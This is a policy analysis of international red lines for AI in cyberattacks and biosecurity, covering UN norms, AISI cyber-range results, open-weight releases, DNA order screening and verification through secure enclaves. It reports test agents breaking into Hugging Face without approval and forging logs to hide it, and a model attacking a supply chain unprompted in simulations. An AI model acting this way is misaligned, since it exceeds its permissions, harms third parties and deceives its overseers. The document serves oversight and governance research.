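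The US-China accord was narrower. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The accord did not cover ordinary espionage. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun about a year before the accord, so other causes probably contributed. By late 2018 a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the accord allowed. The accord may have reduced one kind of theft for two or three years.

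The UN now has a permanent body for following up the norms, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that members will meet every year and review how the body works in the fifth year. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block one. Members still disagree about whether to carry out the existing norms or write binding ones. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July. A binding rule would not obviously have protected Ukraine's grid, since Russia denied carrying out the attack and never claimed that the norms allowed it.

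AI is fairly new to these diplomats. The Mechanism's predecessor had no mandate to discuss it, but the Mechanism can choose its own topics, and its chair also co-chairs the UN's dialogue on AI governance. EU Cyber Direct still expects modest results at first, such as a working directory of emergency contacts and a shared understanding of how the norms apply to ransomware. The former Canadian diplomat Paul Meyer wrote in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced efforts to devise norms.

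### Four lines proposed for AI

Most of the current ideas fit into four groups:

1. **Protected targets.** Nobody may direct an AI system to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems.
2. **A responsible human.** Nobody may run an autonomous cyber operation unless a particular person has approved it and answers for it.
3. **Release.** No developer may release a model above a set level of offensive ability without safeguards.
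4. **Access.** Governments and developers must keep such models away from criminals and terrorists.

Imran Khalid makes a version of the first proposal in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), asking Washington and Beijing to agree which kinds of civilian infrastructure are off limits. Khalid also wants them to agree on how each side should respond when an autonomous system does something neither government ordered. Nuclear specialists have long wanted to protect command systems, because a government that found an intruder there might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

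It would be better to restate the 2015 norm and confirm that it covers AI agents than to limit this line to "AI-directed" attacks. The norm already covers attacks by any means, and an attack on a hospital harms patients just as much when a person chose the target. A government accused of breaking the narrower rule could also claim that a human was in charge.

The second proposal draws on ideas about human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) counts cyber operations among the high-risk uses of AI that need independent review, audit logs and approval in proportion to the danger. Those recommendations are for domestic rules. An international version would have to define what the responsible person approves. An officer might tell an agent to map a foreign ministry's network without knowing that the agent will reach it through a supplier that also serves hospitals.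 Approval would give little control unless it covered the targets, how far the agent may spread and who can stop it.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting broad access to abilities that favour attackers. Some developers already have their own thresholds. For example, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

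Washington and Beijing have come closest to agreeing on access, the subject of the protocol they discussed in May 2026, though neither wanted to stifle innovation, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described China's motives in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, saying that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos as hype. They then began to worry, she said, that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed.

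By September, Washington had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A month later, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases. The ban would therefore do little about models that criminals can already download.

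An access line appeals to both governments because it doesn't restrict their own agencies. For the same reason, it would do nothing about the operations each fears from the other.

### Britain's hardest test lasted one round

A release line needs a threshold, and cyber thresholds go out of date quickly. AISI has tracked this with a series of simulated networks.

| Model | Network | Successful runs |
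|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "The Last Ones", small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| A later version of Claude Mythos Preview | "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 |
| The same later version | "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest network | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Zero Energy" | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | "Zero Energy" | 12 of 12 |

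AISI reported the April result, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for the later version. The other results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AISI spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with a security company. AISI's earlier networks each had a weak path for models to find, but it deliberately left none in this one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on every run without human help. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

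The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was defending the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Many large companies do have people watching for intruders. At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all twelve were on the same network. The result is best read as evidence of what someone using a model without safeguards could do to a well-built network that nobody is watching.

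If governments had agreed in April to restrict any model that could beat AISI's hardest network, they would have needed a new test by December, because the strongest models had beaten both that network and its replacement. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, models would handle tasks about six times longer after one year and about 34 times longer after two. A treaty with a fixed threshold could take two years to negotiate and be obsolete before it took effect. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, which would make tasks only eight times longer after two years. Because the estimates differ so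 much, negotiators would struggle to predict how soon a threshold would need revision.

Testers can also disagree about which side of a line a model is on. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are "Critical". But when the testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's definition of "Critical" has two parts. AISI's network mainly tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, while Irregular's challenges mainly test whether it can find unknown flaws in well-protected products. A treaty with the same wording would leave governments open to the same disagreement.

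OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale despite its Critical rating. A release line would permit this if the safeguards were good enough, so governments would also need a standard for safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones. A standard would have to measure the whole system, including how soon the company notices someone who keeps trying.

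### What if anyone can download the model?

Safeguards of this kind depend on the developer running the model, so for open models the developer has to limit the ability itself.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it published in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the method. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, partly because its general data included security material. It removed that material from two stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared how well versions of the model could attack real software with recently disclosed flaws, using an in-house test that allowed three attempts per task.

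| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the full set of scores. Removing attack data lowered the score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the gain since K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers do. But a rule that only required developers to remove attack data would still have allowed a model that solves four tasks in five.

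Removing more data might not help much, because much of the skill seems to come from general programming ability. AISI has drawn a similar conclusion about other models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer who wanted a very low score might have to publish a model that is worse at programming. Someone who downloads the weights could also retrain the model on security material. Testers would therefore need to find out, before publication, what the model can do after a realistic amount of retraining, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

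Moonshot defends the release with its own principle that open weights should not extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But that limit rises as closed models improve. If the best closed models solve every task next year, the same principle would soon let Moonshot publish a model that solves nearly all of them. The principle also treats a model protected by refusals and account checks as equivalent to one without them. An open model can be weaker than the best closed one and still be the strongest that a criminal can use without interference.

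In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, so a publication ban covering only the most advanced models would not have prevented most of these attacks. Keeping models closed doesn't fully solve the access problem either, because attackers can buy access from resellers.

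A strict release line would be politically lopsided, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models and the leading American companies mostly sell access. A delay might be easier to accept. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could first give it to organisations that maintain important software, in any country, and publish the weights after a fixed number of months. The time gained may be short, because open models were only 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. But Moonshot reasonably argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Unlike a permanent ban, a delay would keep that benefit.

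### Three cases

The four AI lines and the two rules of 2015 would treat three plausible cases very differently.

In one case, a state sends an AI agent into a neighbour's power grid to see how the grid works, and the agent leaves without changing anything. In another, a company publishes the weights of a model that can break into well-built networks. In the last, a test agent enters a third party's system without the agent's developer knowing, as happened at Hugging Face.

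| Line | State probes a grid | Company publishes weights | Test agent enters another's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 infrastructure norm | Probably not, without damage | No | No, since no state intended it |
| 2015 US-China accord | No | No | No |
| Protected targets | Only if "attack" includes entry | No | Only if the system is on the list |
| Responsible human | No, if an officer approved it | No | Yes, if someone must approve each target |
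| Release | No | Yes, if a good test puts the model above the threshold | No, since the model was internal |
| Access | No, since the user is a state | Yes, since criminals can download it | No |

Nearly all of the possible red lines would fail to cover an intruder who enters a power grid's systems without causing damage. This gap matters because the same access can be used to gather information or to prepare a blackout, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief* announcement. To cover this kind of intrusion, governments would have to forbid entry as well as damage.

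There is a good argument for forbidding intrusion itself when the intruder is an AI agent. A human spy who is told only to look will usually comply, but an agent might change a setting to finish its task and cause a blackout that nobody ordered. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Governments could therefore forbid autonomous agents from entering a short list of systems where a mistake could kill people quickly or start a war, such as the controls of power stations, hospital equipment and nuclear command. Such a rule, specific to AI, would add something to the 2015 norms.

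Only the release and access red lines apply to published weights, and both depend on testing the model before release. If the test underestimates the model's capabilities, nobody can undo the release after discovering the error.

The third case depends on what "responsible" means. Someone at OpenAI started the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody approved the break-in itself. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide it by forging logs, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If starting the test counts as approval, OpenAI didn't cross the line. A clearer rule would forbid developers to let their agents enter a system without its owner's permission. But several companies would have broken that rule within a few months. Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic,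 OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. The rule would therefore work only with proportionate penalties.

### Would states accept limits on hacking?

One obstacle is that attack and defence use largely the same skills. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Limiting AI's ability to find flaws would slow those repairs too. Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that Horne still thought an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was possible.

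Despite the overlap, the two sides may not benefit equally. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely. For example, an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital can't risk a crash when it uses an agent to make repairs. The evidence has changed quickly. In September, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks, but two months later the NCSC announced its "marked rise".

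The overlap between offensive and defensive cyber capabilities is a strong objection to permanently limiting what models can do. It is a much weaker objection to temporary delays that give defenders access first, and it barely applies to rules about targets or permission, because defending one hospital's network doesn't require breaking into another's.

States are also very unlikely to give up espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of links to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations. By June 2026 the NSA was reportedly preparing Mythos for offensive operations. Khalid cites both cases and calls it "a wish" to ask China to forgo abilities the United States is already using. This seems right, and it rules out a general ban between rivals on AI-assisted hacking.

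The 2015 accord suggests a way around the problem, since it prohibited espionage for one purpose and left the rest alone. States could similarly agree to keep AI agents out of a few dangerous systems while continuing to spy on ministries. Each would give up some useful information in exchange for a lower risk that the other's agent causes a disaster by mistake. The accord lasted only while both governments thought it was worth keeping, and this bargain would have the same weakness.

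Attribution is also slow. A state can hide behind criminals or a downloaded model, and Hugging Face needed five days to learn whose agents had attacked it, even though the developer eventually came forward. This matters more for some red lines than others. A company that publishes weights does so under its own name, so nobody has to trace it. A developer can use its logs to find out which of its agents entered someone else's network, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude. A ban on attacking protected targets is the hardest to enforce, because a state that runs its own copy of a model has no outside company watching it.

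Governments could reduce the harm from slow attribution by adding a duty to help that applies before anyone knows who is responsible. The 2015 UN norms already ask states to help when another country's critical infrastructure is under attack. For AI, that could mean having developers search their logs and stop any agent they find to be involved. A hospital could then get help in the first hours of an attack, even if investigators needed months to identify the attacker.

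## What could a biosecurity red line forbid?

Many people consider biology an easier case than cyber, because governments have already outlawed biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring them, and nearly every country has joined. It covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban also applies to weapons designed with AI. Members must also stop anyone on their territory from making such weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw their production by terrorists.

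Governments also have little to gain from helping terrorists develop biological weapons. A contagious disease could easily spread back to the country that helped, whereas a state can gain useful information by breaking into a rival's computers. A biosecurity red line for AI would therefore mostly require governments to prevent something they have already promised to prevent, though they have never agreed on how to check compliance.

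### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's role until 1992.

From 1995 diplomats tried to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention under which countries would declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the American negotiator's reasons. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be turned to weapons work.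 The United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites. Inspectors would have visited only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might have exposed trade secrets and biodefence work.

The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Some countries wanted an end to the export controls that limited their access to biotechnology, and the United States and its allies would not accept that.

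A new round of talks began after a review conference in 2022. By the end of August 2026, diplomats had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But nothing is final until every country accepts the whole text, so the talks are further from success than that percentage suggests. On verification, the draft proposes another working group, and diplomats were still arguing about whether anything it discussed could be legally binding. The United States was among those raising questions about the legally binding wording, although Trump had told the UN in September 2025 that the US would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Italy's ambassador warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement. The last session is due from 7 to 11 December.

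An AI red line would be easier to check in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models. But university teams can build specialised biology tools, and those teams are nearly as scattered as the laboratories that the protocol's negotiators could not find a way to check.

### Four places to draw the line

Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon with AI would need advice, possibly a design, and physical materials. Governments could intervene at several points:

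| Place | What the line would forbid | Whom it would bind | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | Offering a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon | AI developers and companies that host models | Safeguards are weak once anyone can download the weights |
| Biological design tools | Publishing a tool above an agreed level of dangerous ability without safeguards | Universities, companies and research funders | Many builders and few agreed tests |
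| Training data | Sharing the most sensitive data, or training on it, without permission | Databases, laboratories, journals and developers | Nobody can recall data that is already public |
| DNA orders | Selling synthetic DNA without checking the order and the customer | DNA suppliers and makers of machines that print DNA | Suppliers in countries without rules |

The line on answers is the most familiar, because leading developers already train their models to refuse such requests, but refusals aren't reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developers are distributing models that have dangerous biochemical abilities and whose safeguards people can "consistently" get around. The line is also hard to define, since a student working on vaccines and a would-be attacker may ask the same question.

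Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. They can propose new sequences or predict the effects of changing one. Most are much smaller than frontier chatbots, so a threshold based on training compute would probably miss them. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) instead proposes "if-then" rules, under which a response agreed in advance begins if a tool gains a specified hazardous ability. No existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way.

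In 2025, scientists in California used a design tool to create working viruses that infect bacteria. The tool's builders had excluded viruses that infect people and animals from its training data, which is roughly what a data line would require. The Singapore Consensus describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open model. Filtering might work better here than it did in Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking, because a model has to learn specific facts about a pathogen from data. Anyone who has the excluded data could still retrain the model on it.

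A red line on DNA orders has a big advantage over the others because it works regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any. But it can't stop someone who gets a pathogen another way.

### Do models help people with dangerous biology?

Models clearly help novices with biology questions on a computer, but the evidence that they help in a laboratory is much weaker.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned about half to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The others had only the internet.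 Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments.

Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that this result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate.

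There were some signs that models helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 means they may not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

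One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing laboratory work. Another is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with models had made the right choices on paper, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Twelve succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there was up to 41%, not the 21% that had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more benefit. But nobody has yet run one of this size with current models, and people given better advice may not get better results.

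The evidence from computer-based tasks is more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use them well may gain more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

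This study has limits too. Participants knew whether they had a model, some had experience testing AI, and a few found questions from two of the public sets online. None had to make anything work in a laboratory.

There is much less evidence about experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic trial with 30 experts in 2024 found no significant benefit from Claude 3, but that model is long out of date. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Scientists from neighbouring fields might gain more, because a model can fill in what they don't know. They may deserve more attention than complete novices, since they already have laboratory skills.

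Automation could also make those skills less important. AI agents match or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that major AI companies use, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. In Shanghai, scientists have built a laboratory where AI agents plan and run experiments from ordinary written requests. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still set up the equipment, prepared the materials and fixed some failures, and that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

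Some specialists think governments already rely too much on attackers' inexperience, which Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) call a weak security strategy in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. The laboratory trial does not settle whether they are right. More than nine in ten participants failed to finish, but a country's security depends on the few who succeed, and five people finished without any AI.

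### When developers switched on stronger safeguards

Anthropic introduced stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological and similar weapons. They include filters for weapons-related conversations and tighter security for the weights. Zhang and colleagues report that trials in which novices planned how to acquire a weapon contributed to the decision. People using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, although earlier studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

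OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Neither company had shown that its model crossed the threshold, but each acted because it could not rule that out.

A treaty could use the same rule, which would give developers a reason to test carefully. A company that ran poor tests could not rule out danger, so it would have to keep the safeguards on. But the parties would need to agree on which tests are good enough, or a careless company could declare its model safe.

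These decisions also show that a strict ban on models that might give novices this kind of help would come too late. Such models have been on sale since mid-2025, and the Singapore Consensus estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. For closed models, a ban on providing the help, backed by safeguards and access controls, is more realistic.

Open models need a different test, and its result depends on what each model is compared with. The developer Reflection ran a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices plan a weapon more than Moonshot's existing Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the study involved no laboratory work and was not statistically significant. The comparison makes sense for one release, because a new model adds little danger if an equally helpful one is already available. But if every developer uses this comparison,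 the limit on how much help a model may give keeps rising, as it would under Moonshot's principle for hacking ability. Governments could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as people using only a search engine.

### Checking orders for DNA

Scientists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen these orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it.

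An international standard, ISO 20688-2, has included screening requirements since 2024, but it is voluntary unless a government or customer insists on it. National rules are still incomplete. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. A new American policy covers federally funded science, but Congress has not extended it to everyone else, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A privately funded buyer can therefore still use an American supplier that does not screen. NTI says the text of a suitable law already exists.

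The United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This would work best on large exporters and would hardly affect a small company that sells only at home.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers, including makers of machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these goals would be a big improvement but would still leave a serious gap. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular dangerous order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. If the same order went to three suppliers chosen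 at random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one accepted it.

A rule that only required each company to screen orders would therefore be too weak. Suppliers should also have to report suspicious orders to an office that can warn other suppliers in any country. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, and this is a good reason to keep the results of test orders confidential.

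Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed some of them. Suppliers updated their software, but a treaty with a fixed list of forbidden sequences would soon miss new designs. It would be better to require suppliers to pass regularly updated tests. Hopkins recommends building on tests that NIST is developing.

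### Who gets the data?

Restricting data and tools could slow useful research. A scientist who wants to predict how a virus will evolve, or design a vaccine against it, may need the same information as someone who wants to make it more dangerous. Open data also lets other scientists find mistakes. Restrictions are therefore easiest to defend when they cover only a small amount of very sensitive material.

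Lower-income countries also worry that richer ones will use security as an excuse to keep biotechnology for themselves. Article X of the convention says members should share biology for peaceful purposes, but each government interprets its scope for itself, as *BWC Article X* (2025) explains. The old dispute over export controls is still one of the hardest in the current talks. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to materials, technology and expertise, and states that want to keep their right to refuse a transfer. An AI agreement that restricted data or tools would raise the same dispute.

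Tiered access is the most promising compromise. Some biologists have proposed sorting data into levels, as laboratories already do with dangerous organisms. Most data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the most sensitive. The Microsoft-led team similarly published its paper but let an international nonprofit decide who could see the most dangerous details.

The hard part is deciding who approves the researchers. If a few American and European institutions controlled access, a scientist in Nairobi might wait months for data that a colleague in Boston got in a week. A fair system would need reviewers from several regions, a deadline for decisions, written reasons for refusals and a way to appeal. It could also let researchers analyze the data on a secure computer without downloading it.

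In return, richer countries could pay for safer laboratories and free screening software. This would give lower-income countries some of the help they have long asked for under Article X. It would also reduce the risk of accidents, which a red line against weapons would not prevent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into advanced biology, and that policymakers should focus more on accidents.

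### Is biology really easier than cyber?

Governments have a stronger shared interest in a red line for biology, where they have formally renounced the weapons, than in one for cyber, where they still want to spy on each other. But rivals can find it hard to agree on details even in biology. In August 2026, the United States wanted to delete a sentence mentioning the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, from the draft report on the Biological Weapons Convention. China had already accepted a weaker verb than "endorse" and refused to compromise further.

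AI has many legitimate uses in both cybersecurity and biology. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an AI system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. But biology is probably easier to restrict narrowly. Millions of programmers need to find and fix flaws, while far fewer people need detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens. Vetting them is practical as long as the forbidden area stays small. Defenders also need more protection in biology, because a company can sometimes repair software in hours, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

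Breaches of a red line are much harder to detect in biology than in cybersecurity. The AI break-ins of 2026 left logs, and investigators eventually traced several to a developer. Someone with a downloaded model and a small laboratory might leave no sign until people fell ill, and even then doctors could mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Screening DNA orders provides a physical checkpoint that cyberattacks lack, but only where suppliers do it. Governments would also take longer to learn whether a biological red line was working. Cyber incidents are frequent enough to expose a weak rule within months, but a weak biological rule could appear to work for years before a single failure killed many people.

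## How could states check that others comply?

A government that wants to check a rival's promises about AI faces a different problem in each area.

| Promise | What a checker needs to find out | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Whether the tested model is the one now in use | The developer |
| Report serious incidents | Whether anyone kept one quiet | The developer, and sometimes a victim or cloud provider |
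| Keep AI agents out of certain systems | Whether a break-in happened, and who was responsible | The victim and the attacker |
| Screen DNA orders | Whether suppliers refuse the orders they should | Anyone who places a test order |

A developer can offer evidence that it ran a test, but not the same kind of evidence that it never hid an incident or broke into a network. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this asymmetry among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements.

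Nuclear inspectors could often rely on a physical measurement. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method exists for detecting harm from AI before it happens.

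### How to test a model without seeing it

Suppose a foreign institute wants to know whether a company's model can help with biological weapons. The company won't share the model's weights, and the institute wants to keep its test questions secret. If the institute tests the model through the company's ordinary service, the company receives every question, and the institute has to trust the company's promise not to keep them.

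Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that testing a developer's ordinary public service would miss models used only inside the company. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a better-behaved model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that many proposals for secure testing protect the developer's secrets but neglect the tester's.

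It is possible to protect both. The steps below combine a procedure from Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, with the cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose:

1. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns it into a short string, and gives the string to the tester. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The developer is now committed to one version of the model.
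2. The two sides agree on the software for the test. Either may hide parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
3. One side starts a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides can then confirm that the agreed software is running.
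4. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted. The software hashes the weights and stops if the string differs from the one in step 1.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. The agreed result goes to one or both parties, and the enclave shuts down, which destroys its memory key.
6. After release, the machines that serve customers produce commitments to the models they run and the answers they give. The tester picks some of these at random, and a neutral facility reruns them on the committed weights.

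The neutral facility matters because a secure enclave protects data only if whoever houses the machine doesn't tamper with the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one common design, explains that someone with specialised equipment and physical access can break the protection, and that researchers have demonstrated such attacks on current hardware. A cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers, but an intelligence agency might. Harack and colleagues therefore want a data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, where neither can see the other's data.

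### What has been demonstrated

Britain's institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined took part in an early trial. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents it as a test of a method for evaluating frontier models and reports that the evaluation took under two hours. But according to Trask and colleagues, the trial used only GPT-2, a model already long out of date, and five rows of a biology dataset.

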